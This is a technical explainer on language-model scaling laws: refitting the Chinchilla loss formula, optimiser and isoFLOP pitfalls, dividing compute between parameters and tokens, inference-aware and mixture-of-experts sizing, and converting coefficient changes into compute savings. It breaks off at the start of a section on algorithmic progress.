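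The optimiser is more likely to stop too early because the function it minimises curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. In a simulated example without the log-sum-exp form, Czech and colleagues found that the curvature was 3.5×10^11 times greater in the steepest direction than in the flattest. The steep directions were mostly changes in α and β, and the two flattest were almost entirely changes in A and B. An optimiser can therefore meet its stopping rule by improving α and β while A and B are still far from their best values.

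Early stopping made DeepMind's intervals too narrow. Each new fit in the bootstrap stopped close to where it had started, so all the fits gave nearly the same answer. The 80% interval for the allocation exponent a was 0.001 wide. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018 for a, which gives an interval about 50 times as wide. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, matching DeepMind's interval would take 50² × 240, or 600,000 runs. One line of the Besiroglu paper uses 2,116 in place of 50², which gives about 510,000. Both figures are more than a thousand times the number of runs DeepMind trained.

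After the first version of the replication appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the 2022 paper, confirmed on Twitter that averaging the penalties had caused the early stopping.

Rounding caused most of the visible error in the fit. The log-likelihood, which is higher when a set of values makes the observed losses more probable, was 562 for the rounded values, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the refit. A plot of the residuals looks almost as good with the unrounded values as with the refit, but the remaining gap of 42 in log-likelihood is far too large to be chance. Early stopping had a larger effect than rounding on extrapolation, including the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

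The refit's own weakness is that it depends on leaving out five runs. Keeping them raises β from 0.366 to 0.452, about four of the refit's standard errors, and multiplies B by six. Either way, the data term equals one nat at about 1.2 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues don't know why those five runs did so badly. The case against the published values holds with or without them, but β is less certain than its standard error of 0.02 suggests.

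Other researchers had been using the published values for two years by the time of the correction. Besiroglu and colleagues list work that used them, including studies of the cost of serving models and the carbon footprint of training, the design of the small open model TeenyTinyLlama, and several pieces of their own organisation's research.

### The isoFLOP shortcut

Many labs avoid the five-number fit by using the isoFLOP method, which fits a parabola to loss against the log of model size at each compute budget and needs no elaborate optimiser. But Czech and colleagues showed that these parabolas can give the wrong optimal model size even when the data has no noise.

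The lowest point of a fitted parabola can miss the true minimum because the loss curve is not always symmetric. At a fixed budget, making the model k times larger leaves 1/k as many tokens, so the model-size term changes by a factor of k^−α and the data term by k^β. If α and β are equal, the curve is symmetric around its lowest point on a logarithmic axis, as a parabola is. If they differ, one side is steeper, and the lowest point of the fitted parabola shifts toward the shallower side.

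The size of the shift depends on the two exponents and on how the model sizes are spaced, but not on the budget. Every optimal size estimated from the parabolas is therefore off by the same factor, which leaves the allocation exponents correct. With the published exponents and model sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum, the method gives 5.1% too few tokens. With α three times β, it gives 23% too few. With the refit's nearly equal exponents, the bias would be tiny.

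Runs that are poorly centred on the best model size can cause larger errors. Nobody knows that size before the experiment, so the tested sizes may lie mostly on one side of it. If they are off-centre by the same factor at every compute budget, the allocation exponents are still correct. If the offset grows with the budget, the exponents are wrong too, and the error grows with extrapolation. Testing a narrower range of sizes reduces the bias from unequal exponents but makes the fit more sensitive to poor centring.

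To estimate the cost, Czech and colleagues read the isoFLOP data for Meta's Llama 3 models from a published figure. At the budget of the largest model, 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the parabolas gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the Chinchilla formula did. A lab that followed the parabolas could have reached the same loss with 6.5% less compute. The difference is about four times the compute used to train Chinchilla. They estimated the cost at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

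Most of this waste doesn't come from unequal exponents. In a simulation based on the Llama 3 fit, where β is 0.97 times α, the waste was only 0.2%, even when the sampling centres drifted away from the optimum. When the team removed off-centre points and budgets with no clear minimum in loss from the real data, the two methods nearly agreed. The 6.5% figure is also correct only if the direct fit gives the true optimum, which nobody has tested at that scale. It is a stronger reason to place runs carefully than to stop fitting parabolas.

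The direct fit also had lower variance in simulations with equal exponents and perfect centring, where the parabolas have no bias. The parabolas' estimates of the allocation exponent had about eight times the variance of the direct fit's.

### Variable projection

Czech and colleagues also propose an easier way to do the direct fit. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, and ordinary least squares can find the best values of all three without a search. The method, known as variable projection, has four steps:

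1. Choose a pair of values for α and β.
2. Calculate N^−α and D^−β for every run.
3. Solve for the E, A and B that minimise the squared error, and record that error.
4. Repeat for a grid of pairs, then refine the best pair with an optimiser.

The search now covers two unknowns instead of five. A grid of 1,024 points allows 32 values for each exponent, compared with only four values for each unknown when searching all five. In the simulated example, the ratio of steepest to flattest curvature fell from 3.5×10^11 to about 11, so the optimiser is much less likely to stop early.

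On noisy simulated data, the worst error in an allocation exponent was 34% with variable projection, 44% with DeepMind's procedure done properly and 716% with isoFLOP parabolas. Typical errors were similar for the first two methods. The main advantage of variable projection over DeepMind's procedure is therefore simplicity, and a team that already uses the log-sum-exp form and a full grid has little reason to switch.

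Variable projection minimises squared errors in the loss itself, so it has no built-in protection against outliers. On 217 of DeepMind's runs, it gave E = 1.905 and β = 0.459, close to what Besiroglu and colleagues got when they kept the five outliers. A Huber fit to the same runs gave E = 1.827 and β = 0.408, so the choice of penalty can change β by 0.05 even with a perfect optimiser.

### Getting by with fewer runs

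The runs for a scaling study can cost millions of dollars, and two papers from 2026 describe methods intended to save money by using earlier results to choose each new run. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) start with a small set of cheap runs and find several sets of values that fit them about equally well. For each candidate run, they estimate how much it would reduce the uncertainty about large models, both within each fit and between the competing fits. They weigh that gain against the run's cost, train the best candidate, refit and repeat.

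They tested the method on existing datasets by revealing a run's result only when the method selected that run. One dataset had 404 runs from the Farseer models, which they fitted with a nine-number formula. With 10% of the total compute, the method explained 93% of the variation in the losses of larger, held-out models. Using all the runs explained 91%, and choosing the runs that needed the least compute first explained 68%. Fewer runs can give better predictions than the full set because no formula is exactly right, and many low-compute runs can make the formula fit small models at the expense of large ones. The method is less reliable when large models behave in ways that neither the small runs nor the formula can capture.

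Jha and colleagues (September 2026) also choose the training settings adaptively. Most runs in a full grid only show that a particular learning rate or batch size is bad, and the final fit doesn't include them. The team uses Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the loss of every untried run and how uncertain each prediction is. The search starts with runs that need little compute and gradually moves to ones that need more. The statistical model's predictions then fill the gaps in the grid, and the team fits the scaling law to both the real and predicted losses.

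On a grid of 909 runs that had used about a quarter of Chinchilla's training compute, the method came close to the full grid's result using a tenth to a hundredth of the compute. That result is for a simpler law whose only input is compute. With 1% of the grid's compute, the method's predictions at 10^29 FLOP differed from the full grid's by 1.6% on average. The 1.6% compares two extrapolations, since nobody has trained a model at that scale.

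For the five-number formula, the method also recovered α, β and E sooner than a standard search, but how much sooner varied between datasets. It helped little on a dataset with 1,911 runs but only five model sizes. All these tests replayed finished experiments, and the team has yet to use the method to plan a new one.

### Symptoms of a bad fit

Several warning signs are visible without training any further models:

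- The values change when the optimiser restarts from its own answer or uses a stricter stopping threshold. It had not finished.
- The bootstrap intervals are much narrower than the number of runs can justify, or an estimate lies outside its own interval.
- Nearly all the residuals have the same sign. A small change in E would fix this, so a finished fit shouldn't have the problem. The likely causes are rounded exponents or a copying error.
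- The residuals follow a pattern in N, D or compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, suggests looking for a change of regime, an effect of the data mixture or a problem in training. The formula itself may also be too simple, which is why Meta's Skaling version adds an exponent.
- Removing a few runs changes a value by several standard errors. If E changes, the exponents usually change with it.
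- The best starting point is at the edge of the grid, or only one of thousands of starts reaches the lowest value.
- Least squares gives a negative E, A or B, or exactly zero if the software forbids negative values. The runs probably don't vary N and D enough to separate the terms.
- The recommended ratio of tokens to parameters changes with the range of ratios in the data.
- The direct fit and the isoFLOP curves disagree on the same runs. This sign was already visible in DeepMind's paper in 2022.

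## Dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens

Once a team has the five numbers, it can calculate the best model size for any training budget without further runs. The budget fixes C, and since C ≈ 6ND, a larger model has to train on proportionally fewer tokens. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the model-size term falls and the data term rises. Raising N by 1% lowers the model-size term by about α percent of its value. It also lowers D by 1%, which raises the data term by about β percent of its value. At the lowest loss the two changes cancel:

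α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Setting the derivative of L with respect to N to zero gives the same condition. The left side measures the benefit of a small percentage increase in parameters, and the right side measures the benefit of the same percentage increase in tokens. In the refit, the two sides are 0.017 and 0.048 for Gopher, which was trained on too little text for its size. They are 0.028 and 0.027 for Chinchilla, which is nearly balanced.

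At the optimum, the model-size term makes up β/(α+β) of the reducible loss (51% in the refit), so the two terms are equal only if α = β.

Solving the condition for N and D gives the optimum as a pair of power laws, in the form Hoffmann and colleagues published:

N = G·(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^b

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β)

The exponent for model size has β in its numerator because a larger β makes the data term fall faster as tokens are added. A little extra text then keeps the data term in balance with the parameter term, so more of a budget increase can go to parameters. The refit gives G = 0.120, with exponents a = 0.513 for parameters and b = 0.487 for tokens. A lab with ten times the compute should therefore use about 3.3 times the parameters and 3.1 times the tokens.

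Along this path both terms shrink at the same rate, so the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Pearce and Song give αβ/(α+β) as 0.178 for the refit and 0.155 for the published fit. With 0.178, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, because halving A/N^α takes 7.3 times the parameters, halving B/D^β takes 6.7 times the tokens, and compute is proportional to the product of parameters and tokens.

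### One budget, three answers

For Gopher's budget of 5.76×10^23 FLOP, C/6 is 9.6×10^22. Raising this to the power 0.5126 gives 6.04×10^11, and multiplying by G gives 72 billion parameters. Dividing 9.6×10^22 by the number of parameters gives 1.33 trillion tokens. The published values lead to very different plans:

| Fit | a | G | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
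| Refit | 0.513 | 0.120 | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 |
| Published, unrounded | 0.456 | 1.30 | 40 billion | 2.38 trillion | 59 |
| Published, rounded | 0.452 | 1.34 | 32 billion | 2.98 trillion | 93 |

Rounding alone moves the recommended ratio from 59 to 93. If the refit is right, the 40-billion-parameter plan ends with a loss only 0.003 nats above the optimum, and the 32-billion-parameter plan 0.007 nats above it. These gaps are small, but a lab following the optimum could reach the same losses with about 11% and 20% less compute, respectively.

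### Where 20 tokens per parameter comes from

Dividing the optimal D by the optimal N gives the ratio that people quote as the Chinchilla rule:

D/N = (1/G²)·(C/6)^(b−a)

The ratio of tokens to parameters in this equation depends on A, B, α and β, and is not fixed at 20. It stays constant as compute grows only if α equals β, which makes b − a zero. The ratio falls slowly in the refit, where β is slightly larger than α, and rises in the published fit, where β is smaller than α.

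| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters, refit | Tokens, refit | Predicted loss, refit | Tokens per parameter, refit | Tokens per parameter, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.85 billion | 20 billion | 2.553 | 23 | 28 |
| 10^22 | 9.0 billion | 184 billion | 2.141 | 20 | 42 |
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.960 | 18 | 62 |
| 10^26 | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.880 | 16 | 93 |

When the exponents are equal, the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters simplifies to (B/A)^(1/α). This equals D₀/N₀, where D₀ is the number of tokens at which the data term is one nat and N₀ is the number of parameters at which the model-size term is one nat. Liu and Gore's fit to the DeepMind runs, with both exponents fixed at 1/3, gives 24 tokens per parameter at every budget. Their fit to the Farseer models gives 21.

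The ratio is also sensitive to the coefficients. Raising B alone by 10% raises the recommended ratio by 31%. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, for compute budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, their refit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Adding back the five excluded runs gives a best estimate of 25.6. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is therefore best treated as a rough estimate, somewhere in the low tens.

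*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the rule an empirical calibration based on real runs rather than a number that follows cleanly from the fitted coefficients. That is accurate for the published coefficients but less accurate for the refit, which gives 18 to 23 tokens per parameter for budgets between 10^20 and 10^24 FLOP.

Other groups have found different ratios, and researchers disagree about why. According to Porian and colleagues, the MiniCPM team found that a higher ratio of tokens to parameters was best and credited improvements in model design since 2022. But Porian's team used most of the same improvements and found an optimum of 14 to 16 tokens per parameter on one web dataset and 11 to 22 on another. DeepSeek found that the best model size on OpenWebText2 grew as C^0.578, which would make the ratio of tokens to parameters fall as compute grows, and suggested that cleaner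 text favours larger models. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, because the runs were large for a dataset of 30 billion tokens.

### Why Kaplan's team recommended much larger models

Kaplan's law, as Porian and colleagues quote it, gives the best model size for a compute budget C as 1.3 billion parameters multiplied by (C/(8.64×10^19))^0.73. At Gopher's budget this is about 800 billion parameters, which leaves compute for only 120 billion tokens, or 0.15 tokens per parameter. The refit predicts a loss of 2.037 nats for such a model, compared with 1.974 at the optimum. A compute-optimal model could reach 2.037 with less than a sixth of the compute.

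Each correction that Porian and colleagues made to Kaplan's setup brought the recommended size down:

| Setup | Predicted best size at Chinchilla's compute | Range of best tokens per parameter in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | about 3 trillion | 8 to 1,536 |
| Final layer's compute included | 787 billion | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up also shortened | 292 billion | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 183 billion | 10 to 39 |
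| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 77 billion | 14 to 16 |

The final layer turns the model's internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out of both model size and compute. It holds over 90% of the counted parameters in Porian's smallest model and about 8% in the largest. Leaving it out makes the best models for small budgets look far smaller than they are, so the best size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

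The warm-up problem has a similar effect. Kaplan's learning rate took about 1.6 billion tokens to reach its peak, whatever the model's size. A small compute budget is best spent on fewer tokens than that, so small models had to train for longer than they should have just to finish the warm-up. After the warm-up, they needed few extra tokens, and nearly all additional compute seemed best spent on model size. The batch size was also a problem, because with about 524,000 tokens in every batch, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

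Pearce and Song show mathematically how much the choice of parameter count alone can change a. In DeepMind's models, the total number of parameters is close to n + 47,491·n^(1/3), where n is the count without embeddings. In a very small model the second part dominates, so the total grows only as the cube root of n, and the model-size term falls as n^(−α/3) instead of n^(−α). Putting α/3 in place of α in the formula for a gives 0.76. In a very large model the embeddings are negligible and a returns to 0.51. The two parts are equal at about 10 million non-embedding parameters, in the middle of Kaplan's range of 768 to 1.5 billion, so a single power law fitted across that range hides the change in a.

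Pearce and Song confirmed this by training five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Whether embeddings are counted also helps explain why the two teams found different laws for loss against compute. Kaplan's loss fell as C^−0.057. Pearce and Song got C^−0.069 when they generated data from the refit, left out the embeddings and fitted a curve with no constant term.

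Both papers contradict Hoffmann and colleagues, who had blamed Kaplan's higher exponent on his learning-rate schedule. In Porian's experiments, matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length made little difference. In Pearce and Song's small models, switching from Kaplan's kind of schedule to Hoffmann's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, but it should have fallen if Hoffmann and colleagues were right.

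A more generous reading is possible, because a learning-rate schedule includes the warm-up, which did matter. Porian and colleagues consider this reading but point out that DeepMind's supporting experiment varied only the decay. Hoffmann and colleagues also mentioned that many of Kaplan's models were very small. That explanation has held up better, since the counting and warm-up errors both distort results most in small models.

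The two reconciliations differ over how much the counting explains. Pearce and Song consider it the main cause and did not look at warm-up. In experiments by Porian et al., counting was the largest factor but left more than half of the gap unexplained. Porian et al. have stronger evidence on this point because they trained real models with about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song, though still far less than DeepMind used.

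### The price of a smaller model

The optimum minimises training compute for a given loss. A developer who wants a smaller model can still reach the same loss by training it on more text. The refit gives these alternatives to Chinchilla, all with its predicted loss of 1.974 nats:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.0× | 20 |
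| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.06× | 42 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3× | 104 |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 2.0× | 312 |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 3.3× | 811 |
| 15 billion | 76 trillion | 12× | 5,080 |
| 12 billion | 1,290 trillion | 158× | 108,000 |

Matching Chinchilla's loss with a model half the size takes 2.6 times the tokens but only 1.3 times the compute, because each token takes half as much compute to process. The compute needed rises steeply as the model shrinks further. Below about 11 billion parameters, the model-size term alone exceeds Chinchilla's entire reducible loss, so no amount of data is enough to match it.

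For a given loss, this minimum size is always the same fraction of the compute-optimal size, a^(1/α), which is 15% in the refit and 10% in the published fit. A post on the blog Educating Silicon, which worked out a similar table from the refit, also treats the region below 20% as a practical limit. It calculates that a model at 15% would need almost 600,000 times the compute.

Doubling Chinchilla to 140 billion parameters would cut the text needed to reach the same loss to about 790 billion tokens and raise the training compute by 13%. Even an infinitely large model would need about 190 billion tokens to reach that loss. Educating Silicon suggests that oversized models might make sense in robotics or medicine, where data can be scarcer than compute.

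### Counting the cost of use

Developers accept the extra training cost because they pay for a model's size again every time someone uses it. Processing one token in use takes about 2N FLOP, since there is no backward pass. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore minimise

6ND + 2NI

for a fixed loss, where I is the number of tokens the model will read and write over its lifetime. The balance condition becomes

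α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β × (1 + I/(3D))

If I is small compared with D, this reduces to the old condition. If the model will process three times as many tokens in use as in training, the factor in brackets is 2, so the optimal model is smaller and its model-size term is larger. The equations for N and D no longer have a closed-form solution, so Sardana and colleagues solve them numerically.

If Chinchilla were going to process 10 trillion tokens in use, the model with the same loss and the least total compute for training and use would, under the refit, have about 35 billion parameters and train on 3.6 trillion tokens. It would take about 26% less total compute than the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The smaller model takes more compute to train, but its total falls below Chinchilla's after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use.

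Sardana and colleagues used the published coefficients and found similar savings. For a developer planning a 13-billion-parameter model and expecting 2 trillion tokens of inference, training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer saves 17% of the total compute. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of inference, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28%.

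The case for small models is stronger when measured in money rather than compute. Training typically uses about half of a chip's peak speed, but generating text one token at a time can use as little as 1%. At 2 trillion tokens of use, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model takes only 1.3% more compute than the best alternative of equal quality, but it costs 36% more. The cost estimate assumes particular hardware prices and that the model's weights are compressed to 8 bits for use. The method also needs a forecast of demand before training starts, and it assumes that demand depends only on the model's loss, although a smaller model that answers faster may attract more users.

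Some applications sample many answers to each question and keep a correct one, which makes small models even more attractive. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) add a fourth term to the formula, which falls as a power of the number of attempts. With a fixed inference budget, halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts. The researchers fitted the formula to 106 models and set this budget at 140 billion FLOP, the compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses to generate one token. The predicted optimum rose far above 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained models in the predicted region, and these beat the compute-optimal ones at equal compute. However, all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the score counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, whereas in practice a person or program must still identify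 the right answer.

### Does the formula hold that far out?

These calculations apply the data term at ratios well above those in the DeepMind runs, nearly all of which used fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters to test higher ratios. The smallest went up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling. They found no evidence of a critical size below which a model can never match a larger compute-optimal one.

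Their result is consistent with the formula, which predicts both a critical size and a loss that keeps falling as the training text grows. For a 150-million-parameter model at 10,000 tokens per parameter, the data term in the refit is still 0.073 nats, and doubling the text again would reduce it by 0.016 nats. The formula would be contradicted if that model could match a compute-optimal model of more than about a billion parameters, because the refit rules this out however much text the smaller model is trained on.

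They also found that the formula, when fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, overestimated the benefit of extra text in longer runs. Adding the longer runs to the fit raised β from 0.13 to 0.24 and E from 0.17 to 1.45. An E of 0.17 nats is far below any credible entropy of text, so the first fit was poorly determined and may exaggerate the problem. But even with all the data, no fit described the smallest model's longest runs well.

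The refit corrects the published fit by predicting a smaller gain from extra tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens instead of 160 billion lowers the predicted loss by 0.19 nats under the published fit and 0.13 under the refit. We don't know whether 0.13 is still too high, because neither fit used runs with anywhere near 1,875 tokens per parameter.

*Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) also concludes that a law meant for such models needs data from overtrained runs, which go past the compute-optimal ratio. In one of its tests, the Chinchilla formula mispredicted losses by 11.8% to 13.4%, while a version that accounts for the model's shape was within 0.72%. The team fitted both to only six data points, very few for an equation with five unknowns, so the gap reflects the sparse data more than the formula itself.

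### What developers do now

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is now used mainly in research, where it sets a convenient standard training length for comparing model designs. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), for example, trains models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters on about 10 to 40 billion tokens and calls this "chinchilla-optimal".

Models built for deployment are now far from the compute-optimal split. The table applies the refit to Meta's Llama models, using token counts from Sardana and colleagues. The last two columns give the size of the compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss, and how much more training compute Meta used than that model would need.

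| Model | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Equivalent compute-optimal size | Training compute compared with that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1 trillion | 143 | 16 billion | 1.4× |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 286 | 20 billion | 1.9× |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 34 billion | 5.5× |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 214 | 186 billion | 1.7× |

Llama 3 8B thus took 5.5 times the necessary training compute in exchange for a model that needs about a quarter as much compute to run. These figures are rough, since Meta's training text and architecture differ from DeepMind's. Educating Silicon puts the equivalent of Llama 3 70B higher, at about 260 billion parameters, but only because it looks up a tenfold rise in tokens per parameter in a column of total tokens.

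### Two values of N in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its blocks, the experts, for each token, so it has a total parameter count and a much smaller active one. Training compute depends on the active count and is about 6 × active parameters × D. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) avoids choosing an N at all and multiplies D by the FLOP each token actually uses. The two counts give very different ratios for the same model. The examples come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its open models, and *EMO* (2026), a research paper on a smaller one:

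| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |
| EMO | 14 billion | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 71 | 1,000 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of 21 tokens per total parameter matches the Chinchilla rule only by coincidence. The rule comes from a trade-off in which every parameter adds to the compute needed for every token, but most of this model's parameters are inactive for any given token. Its training took about 9.7×10^24 FLOP, counting only active parameters. Counting all of them would overstate that by a factor of 33. Under the refit, the best dense model for this budget has about 310 billion parameters and is trained on 5.3 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's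 model has about a sixth as many active parameters and five times as many in total.

Neither the active nor the total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model works as N in a formula fitted to dense models. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the refit predicts a loss of 1.93 nats with the active count and 1.87 with the total. The active count leaves out whatever the inactive experts have learned, while the total would be right only if every token used every expert.

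Researchers have therefore fitted new laws with the share of active parameters as a separate input. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) held the compute per token fixed and added more experts. Loss kept falling as the active share shrank, down to the lowest share tested, 0.8%, and the advantage of a smaller share grew with the compute budget. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) found the same with models of up to 79 billion total parameters. A budget counted only in FLOP therefore doesn't determine a best active share, because inactive parameters add no FLOP.

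Inactive experts take up memory, and chips lose time passing tokens between experts. Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon calculated what four server nodes with Nvidia B200 chips could train in five days. The sparsest design in their range had the lowest loss for a given number of FLOP, but the nodes could not complete that many FLOP in five days. They predicted that a design with a larger share of active parameters would finish with a loss 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest one.

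*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) seems to contradict this, finding that the best share of parameters to activate is 40% for a model with 30 billion total parameters and 22% for one with 671 billion. But it holds the total size fixed, so activating more parameters improves the model but also uses more compute, which the comparison doesn't account for. The same paper notes that Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b activate 4% or less, mainly to save on training and use.

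The best ratio of tokens to parameters may also depend on the task. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that, with training compute held fixed, reasoning got worse once the model had too many total parameters for the amount of text. Models did better on tasks that rely on memorised knowledge when they had more parameters per training token. At the same ratio of tokens to total parameters, models that used more experts for each token reasoned better. A developer who cares mostly about reasoning may therefore want more text and more active parameters than a law fitted to average loss would give.

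## Turning a change in a coefficient into savings

A better optimiser or architecture often lowers A or B. The drop means little by itself, but a short calculation converts it into the parameters, tokens or compute that the new method saves.

### From a coefficient to a multiplier

Suppose a new method divides A by k and leaves the other four numbers unchanged. The model-size term becomes

(A/k)/N^α = A/(k·N^α) = A/(k^(1/α)·N)^α

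The last step works because k^(1/α) raised to the power α is k. The right-hand side is the old method's term for a model with k^(1/α) times as many parameters. This holds for every N, so the multiplier is the same at 100 million parameters as at a trillion. By the same steps, dividing B by k is equivalent to multiplying D by k^(1/β).

For a 10% cut, k is 1/0.9, or 1.11. With the refit's exponents, the savings are:

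| Change | Equivalent increase in parameters | Equivalent increase in data | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falls by 10% | 1.35× | none | 1.35× |
| B falls by 10% | none | 1.33× | 1.33× |
| Both fall by 10% | 1.35× | 1.33× | 1.81× |
| A halves | 7.3× | none | 7.3× |
| B halves | none | 6.7× | 6.7× |
| Both halve | 7.3× | 6.7× | 49× |

A change equivalent to multiplying parameters by 1.35 lets a model 26% smaller reach the same loss. For small changes, each 1% reduction in A lowers the loss as much as adding about 1/α percent more parameters, or 2.9%.

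Because the exponents are well below 1, a modest cut in a coefficient has the same effect as a much larger increase in parameters or data. An error in the exponent also changes the estimated saving. With the published β of 0.285, a 10% cut in B would be equivalent to using 1.45 times the data, instead of 1.33 times.

### The saving in compute

The last column of the table assumes that the planner picks the best N and D for the budget both before and after the change. With the old method, that means minimising E + A/N^α + B/D^β over all pairs with 6ND = C. Let r = k^(1/α). With the new method, the loss to minimise is

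E + A/(rN)^α + B/D^β, with 6ND = C

If we write M for rN, the loss becomes E + A/M^α + B/D^β, which is the old formula with M in place of N, and the constraint becomes 6MD = rC. Minimizing the loss with the new method and budget C is therefore the same problem as minimizing it with the old method and budget rC, so the lowest loss is the same. The new method reaches any given loss with 1/r of the compute the old method needs.

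If the new method also multiplies the effective amount of data by s, the constraint becomes 6 × (rN) × (sD) = rsC, so the two savings multiply. The proof doesn't use the power laws, so it holds for any loss formula in which the method only rescales N and D, as long as training takes the same compute per parameter per token as before.

When A falls, the whole saving at a given target loss comes from model size. The best M and D are the same as before, so the model has 1/r as many parameters and trains on the same number of tokens. If the lab keeps its compute budget the same instead, a 10% cut in A makes the best model 14% smaller and lets it train on 16% more tokens. So if a method makes better use of each parameter, the best model for a given budget is smaller.

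The compute needed to get within a given distance of E is proportional to N₀ × D₀, where N₀ and D₀ are the values of N and D at which their terms each equal one nat. With both exponents at 1/3, Liu and Gore find that the reducible loss on the frontier is proportional to the square root of A × B for a given amount of compute, which is equivalent. Their coefficients for Chinchilla and Farseer imply that Farseer needs 2.3 times less compute to get equally close to its own E. The two families were trained on different text, so the saving isn't purely a gain in method.

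If the lab holds model size constant and uses the gain to train on less text, the saving depends on the model's size and how much text it would otherwise have used. For a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, a 10% cut in A allows 1.3 times less data at the same loss. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 8B was, it allows 3.3 times less. The larger model's data term is so small that a slight drop in A/N^α offsets the loss from removing most of its text.

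### Changes in an exponent or in E

A change in an exponent has a different effect. Raising α from 0.3478 to 0.36 with A fixed is equivalent to multiplying N by

N^(0.36/0.3478 − 1) = N^0.035

This is about 2.1 at a billion parameters and 2.6 at a trillion, and it keeps growing.

Holding A fixed assumes that the two methods are equal at N = 1, a model with a single parameter. If they are instead equal at a billion parameters, the higher exponent is equivalent to having only 1.27 times as many parameters at a trillion, and to losing 8% of the parameters at 100 million. A lab that tests ideas only on small models could therefore reject a method that would be better at full size.

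A lower E isn't equivalent to a fixed multiple of compute either. It lowers the loss by the same number of nats at every scale, but the old method needs more and more extra compute to make up those nats as its loss approaches its floor. The same is true whenever two methods' losses differ by a constant amount.

The table compares a constant saving with a constant gap in loss. In the second column, the new method's A and B are both 10% lower, which gives the constant saving. In the third, its loss is 0.03 nats lower at every budget.

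| Compute used by both methods (FLOP) | Loss gap from a fixed 1.81× saving | Compute the old method needs to close a 0.03-nat gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.074 nats | 1.3× |
| 10^22 | 0.032 nats | 1.7× |
| 10^24 | 0.014 nats | 3.8× |
| 10^26 | 0.006 nats | 39× |

Beyond about 6×10^27 FLOP, the old method could never close the 0.03-nat gap. When a method saves a fixed fraction of compute, the gap shrinks in proportion to the reducible loss. Two loss curves that seem to converge as compute grows may therefore represent an unchanged saving, so a shrinking gap doesn't show that the method stops helping at scale.

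The correct way to convert a gap in loss into savings is to divide the compute at which the old method's frontier reaches the new method's loss by the compute the new method used. Czech and colleagues used the same conversion to estimate the compute wasted by the poor allocation they found in the Llama 3 data.

### Dating algorithmic progress

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used multipliers on N and D to estimate how fast training methods improve. They collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, along with 25 evaluations of their own. About 231 had all the information needed: a publication date, parameter count, training set size and test result on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. The models date from 2012 to 2023. To keep a few papers from dominating, the main analysis used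 at most three models from each paper.

They define the effective parameters and effective data of a model published t years after a reference date as

N_eff = N·e^(g_N·t) and D_eff = D·e^(g_D·t)

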